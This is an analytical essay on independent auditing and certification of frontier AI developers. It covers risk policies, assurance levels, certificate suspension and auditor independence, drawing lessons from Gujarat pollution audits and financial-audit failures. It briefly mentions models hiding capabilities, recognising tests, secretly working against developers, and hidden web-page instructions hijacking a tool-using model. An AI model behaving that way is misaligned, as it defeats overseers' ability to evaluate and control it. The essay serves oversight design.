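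For frontier developers, the more relevant European text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter must set measurable risk tiers, test their most capable models against them, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also report to the EU's AI Office. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that the Code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment.

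A regulator can disagree with a developer about whether it has met the Code, and can impose a penalty. But each developer proposes its own limit on acceptable risk, so two signatories may work to different limits. A scheme meant to reassure rivals needs at least some requirements that are the same for everyone and that no developer can change alone. A company's own policy can add to that minimum.

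### Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a standard whose text is controlled by the company being examined. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause if it could not do so in time.

One of the thresholds was the ability of a model to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it issued version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the threshold.

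Williams and Freund list other changes. Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. A security standard designed to stop theft by hostile states was one of Anthropic's own future obligations and is now one of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and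 some of the strictest security measures were probably impossible for one company. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A certification scheme is supposed to reduce this structural problem. If a developer writes its own standard, competition can push it to weaken that standard, just as it can push it to release systems sooner.

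Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first and then warmed to it. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this openly than to leave in place a promise it would probably have broken. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by thezvi, includes harsher criticism from Nathan Calvin, who considers the rewrite an abandonment of the company's commitment to slow down or stop.

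The new policy may be the more honest document, but it is still a poor standard for an outside certificate. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. It commissions an outside review each year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

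The policy also refers to a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic sets and grades itself. One goal was to find at least as many ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons as the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The achievement may be real, but an auditor who certified that Anthropic "met its roadmap goals" would be certifying that it had met targets it chose for itself.

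Some of the changes made the policy stricter or clearer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. It also clarified that AI doubles the rate of progress when two years' progress happens in one, which doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve. In the policy's example, a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. Version 3.4 counts the whole speed-up, as long as automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic later that year raised the safety bar for training its next model and delayed the training from November to January.

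A certifier can limit the damage from changes to a policy without forbidding them. The certificate should name the version of the policy and list what has changed since the last audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already opens with such a list, including two revised thresholds. The scheme could also delay any loosening of the policy, say for 90 days, while the auditor continues to apply the old text. If Northmoor weakened a requirement a week before its audit, it would still fail under the old text.

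### Fixed rules or an argument for safety

A standard can set fixed rules for developers, or it can require them to show that what they have done is safe enough. A fixed rule might be that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights. An auditor can check that quickly, and Northmoor and Eastlake would both know what passing meant. But a company can follow every rule and still be unsafe, especially if the technology has changed since the rules were written. Anthropic ran into this problem with its original safety levels, and left the higher ones largely undefined because it could not specify safeguards for models several generations away.

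The alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's report of August 2026 contains something close to one. Its argument about AI systems with bad goals consists of eight numbered claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Several claims have sub-claims, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately. A list of limitations follows, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

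A reviewer can also accept a conclusion and reject part of the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A checklist with a box for "threshold not crossed" could not have recorded that answer.

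Safety cases have no obvious pass mark, however. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Whoever writes the case also chooses which evidence to present. And a long argument can look stronger than it is. If Northmoor's case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

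Fixed rules suit matters where people already know what good practice is, such as access to weights, record-keeping and the timing of tests. Safety cases suit dangers that depend on what a new model can do. A developer's approval of its own safety case shows only that the developer is convinced, so for rivals to trust it, someone else has to decide whether it is good enough, using criteria published in advance.

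### The four assurance levels

Auditors can apply the same standard with very different degrees of thoroughness. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so a certificate should state both the level and the result.

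The costs below are the paper's rough estimates. "Grey-box" access, which is between black-box and white-box access, lets auditors see some of a model's internals.

| Level | Time and cost | Access and methods | Sample conclusion | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; the auditors' own tests | In three weeks, auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undeclared systems, any deliberate concealment |
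| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records, interviews across departments; auditors repeat some of the company's tests | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample, undeclared training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
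| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision, continuous monitoring | Computing records show no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties, compromised chip suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, physical tests of chips, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

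At AAL-1 the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They can notice when a safeguard plainly doesn't work or a policy contradicts other documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2 the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect carelessness and cherry-picked results, and they check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

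Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This would be a large improvement for customers but a smaller one for rivals, because below AAL-3 auditors can't reliably detect undeclared training runs. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very suspicious reader when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for such readers, including governments that need to verify each other's compliance with an agreement.

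The higher assurance levels do not exist yet. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising their methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

By November 2026 METR's work at Anthropic had come close to AAL-2 in some respects. METR had the private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Anthropic had also shared test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. He acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" of METR's report on the speed of the company's research, which makes the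 findings harder for others to check. METR's accompanying review described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

METR's review was narrower than an AAL-2 audit. It examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and whether the company had judged the resulting risk correctly. A full AAL-2 audit would look at the company's safety practices more broadly, including whether it follows its release procedures. The forecast was therefore about right for the depth of access at one company. It was too optimistic for a standardised service that any frontier developer could buy, because evaluators still had no common rules in September.

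Early 2027 also looks too soon for AAL-3. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, which would help. But AAL-3 requires auditors to follow all of a company's models, computing use and major decisions over several years, with funding from outside the company. A developer could begin such an arrangement by then, but nobody could yet know whether it worked.

### When a certificate should lapse

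A fixed expiry date is a poor defence against a product that changes at irregular times. Suppose Northmoor makes significant changes at random, λ times a year on average, and that a review every T years brings the certificate fully up to date. The certificate then describes the current product for this share of the time:

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

If Northmoor makes two significant changes a year, annual reviews keep the certificate accurate only 43% of the time. Reviews every six months raise this to 63%, and monthly reviews to 92%. If Northmoor makes one significant change a month, even monthly reviews keep the certificate accurate only 63% of the time.

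Brundage and colleagues suggest combining deep reviews with automated monitoring. The deep reviews would take place once or twice a year, and a new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Auditing everything monthly would be very expensive, and much of the work would be wasted because a company's management rarely changes that fast.

Each certificate also has to state what it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lose their status automatically when one of these conditions no longer holds, but they note that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count. Until someone does, a scheme could suspend the affected findings after any of these events:

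- The developer retrains the model, or gives it new tools, longer memory or much more computing power per task.
- The developer weakens a filter or a monitor, or offers the model to a new group of users.
- A serious incident contradicts a finding.
- Outsiders discover a way to get more out of the model than the auditors did.
- The developer loosens the policy that the auditors used as their standard.

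The fourth event can happen without the developer doing anything, so someone has to watch for it. The Code of Practice similarly requires a developer to update its report on a model if new tools, further training or serious incidents undermine its argument that the risk is acceptable.

Suspending the certificate too often would also do harm, because customers would learn to ignore suspensions if even correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions caused one. The developer could instead make small changes without a suspension, within limits set in advance, and the certifier could check a sample of them later.

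The certifier should be responsible for suspending and withdrawing certificates, since it issued them and knows the evidence behind them. But it may hesitate to act if the developer is also its customer, so it is safer if listed events trigger suspension automatically and the certifier decides only whether to lift it. A regulator could stop sales of a dangerous product whether or not the certifier had acted. Customers and rivals need a public register of each certificate's current status, because Northmoor has little reason to remove an old certificate from its website.

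### A model certified in January and changed in March

On 10 January Northmoor receives a certificate that runs until 10 July. It covers Tarn 3 as a chatbot that can only read and write text. Tarn 3 completed 12 of the auditors' 100 hacking tasks, and the standard requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20.

In February Northmoor tells the certifier that from 2 March customers will be able to let Tarn browse the web, run code and send emails. The model's weights will stay exactly the same. The certifier goes through the January findings one by one:

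| January finding | Status for Tarn with tools | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Northmoor accounted for 98% of its chip-hours | Stands | The new tools don't affect past computing records |
| Northmoor ran the required tests before each sampled release | Stands, and auditors add this launch to the sample | The procedure is the same, but this is a new chance to break it |
| Hired attackers failed to steal the weights | Suspended until auditors check the new servers | Code that Tarn runs might reach the machines that store the weights |
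| Tarn completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks | Suspended | Tarn had no tools in January |
| The filters withstood the testers' attacks | Suspended | A web page can contain hidden instructions, which January's testers could not try |

A hospital that uses Tarn without tools can keep relying on the whole certificate. For everyone else, the auditors spend three weeks repeating the suspended tests. With tools, Tarn completes 31 of the 100 hacking tasks, so Northmoor now has to add safeguards. It restricts which networks Tarn can contact, and the testers fail to get around it.

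On 20 April the certifier issues an amended certificate covering Tarn with tools. It still expires on 10 July, because the evidence about Northmoor's management dates from January.

If Northmoor had said nothing, monitoring software might have detected on 2 March that Tarn was contacting outside websites. The certifier would then have had good reason to suspend every finding, including those about management, since they relied partly on Northmoor's promise to report changes. The public register should give the date and scope of the suspension but leave out the test scores, because publishing them could prompt Eastlake to rush.

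## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

An auditor's willingness to report bad news depends heavily on who chooses it, who pays it and who checks its work. A certifier that suspends Tarn's certificate may lose Northmoor as a customer. If a competing certifier would have overlooked the change, Northmoor can switch to it next year, and other certifiers will notice that being strict can lose them customers.

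Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies choose their own auditors. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of a White House statement, reports that the six signatories promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. On that timetable, a company could appoint its auditor before deciding which standards the auditor should hold it to.

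### Inspectors, firms and non-profits

Three kinds of organisation could do the work, and each is weak somewhere.

| | Government inspectors | Private auditors under public supervision | Non-profit evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can use classified knowledge, but struggle to match developers' pay | Can pay well and specialise | Attract researchers who worry about AI risk, but have small teams |
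| Independence | Have no client to please, but answer to politicians | Depend on fees from the companies they examine, unless someone else pays | Have no profit to protect, but need donors and developers' goodwill |
| Speed | Slow to hire and to change rules | Can grow quickly if demand is steady | Quick to change methods, slow to grow |
| Concentration of power | One body holds every developer's secrets and can punish them | Power is spread out, unless a few firms dominate | Little formal power, but a few groups can shape the whole field |

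The case for government inspectors is strongest when the relevant knowledge is dangerous. To judge whether Tarn would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. If the law allows it, inspectors can also enter a developer's premises uninvited and impose fines. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit capable testers, although the institute needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models.

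The main worry is that politics will influence inspections. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of US federal agencies. A developer that loses an argument with the inspectors could then appeal to the inspectors' political superiors. Officials could also use inspections to punish a company they dislike, and they would know the secrets of all its competitors.

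Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the best-known case for private auditors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, a government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators write the detailed rules and compete to achieve the required outcomes at a lower cost. The government can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients miss those outcomes.

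This arrangement would reward people for inventing better tests, which legislators can't do and civil servants have little incentive to do. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must be able to tell whether a regulator is succeeding. That is much harder for catastrophes than for frequent harms, such as leaks of customers' data, where it is feasible. Suppose developers under a lax regulator have a 2% chance of disaster each year, and those under a strict one have 0.5%. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 90% chance of a clean record, against 98% for the strict one. Developers could reasonably choose whichever was cheaper, and the government would have to examine the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

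A non-profit evaluator has less reason to pass systems too easily, because its donors want it to find problems. It can also publish research that no customer would pay for, such as METR's admission that it had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. But donor funding brings its own bias, because an organisation that raises money by warning about AI may find it awkward to report that a model is harmless. Unless a public body licenses non-profits too, nobody can disqualify a careless one.

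### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to appoint and pay auditors comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system.

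| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed fee, above the usual price |
| Rechecks | Auditors had little reason to expect any | Engineers remeasured a random fifth of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' |

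The engineers also took measurements at plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulates (fine dust and soot) broke the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen them to show compliance.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This was a modest change on average, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. If nobody had been able to punish the plants, more truthful audits might not have reduced emissions at all.

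The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment kept plants from shopping for a lenient auditor, and the central pool kept them from withholding payment. Rechecks made it riskier for auditors to invent numbers. The higher fee may have mattered too, since an auditor who is paid very little is unlikely to take real measurements. The accuracy bonus was introduced a year later for the whole group, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that could have changed in that year.

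The results rule out the explanation that the new system simply used more honest auditors, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't their client. The evidence supports the whole package, with a regulator behind it, so it would be a mistake to expect an 80% improvement from an AI scheme that copied only the random assignment.

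Reputation had not been enough to keep most auditors honest. In a companion article, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same four economists found that a few auditors did good work even under the usual system. They suspected that these auditors used their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator's attention, though the evidence was tentative.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another of their experiments in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors had been better at finding the worst polluters when they chose which plants to visit. An AI scheme might therefore do well to randomise who audits Northmoor, but let experienced auditors decide where to spend most of their time.

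Pollution is also easier to recheck than most properties of an AI model. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later. A second AI auditor can recount chip-hours or reread the records of a release decision. But two competent experts may honestly disagree about whether a model would hide dangerous goals, and an accuracy bonus that depended on matching a colleague's opinion might encourage auditors to agree with each other.

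### Enron, Wirecard and the inspector of auditors

Listed companies usually choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. When an Andersen specialist, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after it emerged that the company had hidden large debts. Andersen, which had shredded documents about its work for Enron, collapsed the following year.

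Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members, and compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers fund it. The PCAOB is close to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI.

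The PCAOB's inspectors review selected audits to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 they found too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, and an auditor can reach the right answer on too little evidence, so these rates don't show how many company accounts are wrong. Even so, they are high for an industry with a century of practice, detailed standards and a full-time supervisor. AI auditing has none of these, so an AI audit scheme that reported almost no deficiencies in its first years would deserve suspicion.

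Supervision has not prevented serious failures either. In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. According to the *Financial Times*, EY had for several years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank whether it held the money. EY said the fraud was elaborate and designed to deceive auditors. But another large firm, KPMG, reported after a special investigation of about six months that it could not verify much of Wirecard's business. KPMG had the advantage of a mandate to investigate specific allegations.

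Germany's financial regulator made matters worse in 2019 by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported the irregularities. An AI scheme should therefore require a new review by someone other than the original auditor when an outsider contradicts a certificate.

The public tends to expect more from an audit than auditors promise, which accountants call the "expectation gap". Auditors promise "reasonable assurance" that accounts contain no errors large enough to mislead investors, whether from fraud or mistake, but many people take this as a promise to catch fraud. In its 2024 survey of about 1,900 workplace frauds, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that external auditors had uncovered 3% and tip-offs 43%. The comparison is a little unfair to auditors, because many of these frauds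 were too small to matter in a company's accounts, but it is still a strong argument for a confidential channel between AI auditors and developers' staff. A similar gap is likely in AI if customers read "AAL-1", the lowest assurance level, as "safe".

### Who pays AI's evaluators, and who could replace them

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations of its own choosing examine its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models during training.

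They are funded differently. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it doesn't accept payment from developers for evaluating their models, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. Transluce is also a non-profit. Goodfire is a commercial company, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025, so a firm partly owned by Anthropic will be working inside OpenAI, a rival developer. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a consultant than to an auditor. Counting its work as an audit would repeat part of Andersen's problem, because Goodfire would be judging systems it had helped improve.

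An evaluator that refuses a developer's payment can still depend on the developer for access. Access to unreleased models is worth more to METR than a fee, and a developer can withdraw it. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

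Only a few organisations can do this work. METR has assessed internal models at four leading developers, so a blind spot in its methods would affect its findings on all four. If an AAL-2 audit occupies ten specialists for six months, auditing the 12 companies that have adopted frontier safety policies once a year would take 60 specialists working full time, not counting anyone who rechecks their work. Those specialists would need to understand much more than machine learning. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Jefferson Public Radio summarises, mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, physical safety and incentives inside companies.

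Developers employ many of the people who could fill these jobs. Nobody seems to publish figures on how often staff move between developers and evaluators, but examples are easy to find. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK institute, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who have worked at a developer know where a company might hide a problem. Moves from evaluators to developers are more dangerous, because an evaluator may hope that the company under examination will soon offer a job at several times the salary.

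Audit firms can undermine their own supervision, as KPMG did in financial auditing. It hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of US audit firms, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG partners used the lists to revise those audit files before the inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal exams.

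The pool of people who advise on AI auditing is also small. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, has 13 authors, including Tino Cuéllar. A week later Cuéllar, as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed a state panel's recommendations on the same subject. Even if his advice is excellent, a public body that relied mostly on such experts would often hear from people with a stake in the outcome.

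### What a pool and a lottery would need

Siegel Singh compares the present arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Jefferson Public Radio reports Anthropic has endorsed. In her memo with Garcia, she proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees from the developers.

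Funding is the easy part. If each of the 12 companies had one AAL-2 audit a year, at the rough price of $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give, the pool would need about $12 million a year. Supervision would cost extra. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 draft of the state's auditor registry. That registry would have covered many kinds of AI besides frontier models, so the comparison is loose, but supervising auditors could cost nearly as much as paying them.

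The fee would have to be compulsory, or at least hard to withdraw. The clearinghouse's fees would be optional, so a developer that disliked its auditor could stop paying and leave. Developers would also have to let in whichever auditor the clearinghouse sent. If they could refuse, a pool would remove the pressure of fees but leave the "soft pressure" that Saurous described.

A lottery needs enough auditors to draw from. If four groups were qualified and two had conflicts of interest with Northmoor, Northmoor would know that its auditor would be one of the other two, and could try to win favour with both. The four organisations at OpenAI also do different jobs, so drawing one of them at random for every task would not make sense. A clearinghouse could keep a separate list for each kind of work and draw only where a list had several names. For the rest, a public official could choose the auditor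 and publish the reasons, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

Gujarat's rechecks could work even with only a dozen companies if supervisors rechecked individual findings instead of whole audits. Suppose an auditor makes 200 findings about Northmoor, ten of them false. A supervisor who rechecks 40 at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. For findings that depend on judgement, the supervisor could have a second group examine the same question without seeing the first group's answer. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to give several groups access, which would make such comparisons possible.

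The supervisor must also be able to do without any one auditor. After Andersen's collapse, only four large accounting firms remained. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of seeking a conviction, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three large firms. A regulator that could turn only to METR for a certain kind of assessment would be in a worse position, because METR would know that nobody could replace it if the regulator carried out a threat to revoke its licence.

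### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that together create a regulatory framework for AI auditors, the first in the United States according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. This is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who tests Tarn's hacking ability for some other purpose would probably not have to register.

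Registered auditors may not perform audits where a financial, business or employment interest could reasonably impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months. They must describe the limits of each audit in their report and keep their records for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because their own board supervises them.

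The rule on auditors going to work for companies they have audited became weaker as the bill was revised. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which collects summaries of successive versions, shows that earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply to join Northmoor as soon as its audit ended.

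The other law, SB 813, adds a voluntary higher tier (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organisation" (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider an auditor's staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also set out procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it examines, but not on terms that depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a pass, but Northmoor could still hire someone friendlier next year, and that kind of freedom was part of the problem in Gujarat.

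An earlier draft of the law was much closer to regulatory markets. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes private bodies that would have certified developers for taking "heightened care" and withdrawn certification from models that fell short. An applicant would also have audited its own independence from the industry. Under the final law, IVOs assess risks, and the state explicitly says that it does not endorse any AI system.

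SB 813 may still give developers a reason to seek an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit's use of a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a hospital sues Northmoor because Tarn garbled its patients' records. Northmoor could cite its audit as evidence of care, and the court could give it some weight or very little. The hospital might also cite the audit if the report had warned of the fault and Northmoor had ignored the warning. The clause doesn't require an IVO to have done the audit, so it is unclear how much a developer gains in court by paying for the higher tier.

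Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that brought the deadlines forward. The agency must now publish its requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than before. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for key work on the register. According to Mondaq, registration still becomes compulsory in January 2029, so for about a year auditors may be able to register without having to. In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether frontier developers should have to let an IVO on site and have their safety filings verified, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

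The agency consulted four experts, including Hadfield, and its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or skill, and that the report suggests considering whether officials should assign auditors to developers.

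Set beside the Gujarat reforms, the report moves furthest on who chooses the auditor and least on who pays.

| Part of the Gujarat reform | California's laws of September 2026 | The November report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | The company chooses | The state should consider assigning auditors |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | The company pays, but not according to the result | A surcharge on audit fees, to fund a public computing service |
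| Independent rechecks | Investigations of alleged violations, and annual reports from IVOs | Licences that the state can revoke, and unredacted findings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | None proposed |

The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service, not the auditors. It would also add slightly more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one, giving developers a small incentive to choose the superficial one. A flat fee on every large developer would raise money without creating that incentive.

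The recommendations have no legal force. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that in late November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it before he left office. Some improvements may not need a new law. SB 813 sets the minimum the agency must consider when deciding who qualifies as an IVO, so the agency could presumably ask for more by May 2027. It could require applicants to disclose how much of their income comes from each developer, bar their staff from joining a company for a year after auditing it, and agree to let the state recheck a random sample of their findings.

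## Giving access, carrying out the audit and reporting the result

An auditor can report only what Northmoor lets it see and publish, even if Northmoor neither chose nor pays the auditor. Auditors and developers still negotiate most terms of access and publication case by case, so audits of similar models can differ greatly in what they establish.

### From the first claim to the final report

The two sides first agree on claims specific enough to be proved false. "Northmoor tests its models thoroughly" is too vague to check. "Northmoor ran all its hacking tests on the final version of every model before any employee could use it" could be wrong in several ways, and the auditors should ask for records that would reveal each one. They also agree on the scope of the audit, meaning the models, dates and departments that the auditors may examine.

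They should settle the right to publish before the auditors see anything, because Northmoor will bargain harder once it knows that the findings are bad. The contract needs to state:

- on what grounds Northmoor may remove material from the report, and who decides if the auditors object
- whether the auditors may tell readers that Northmoor removed something important
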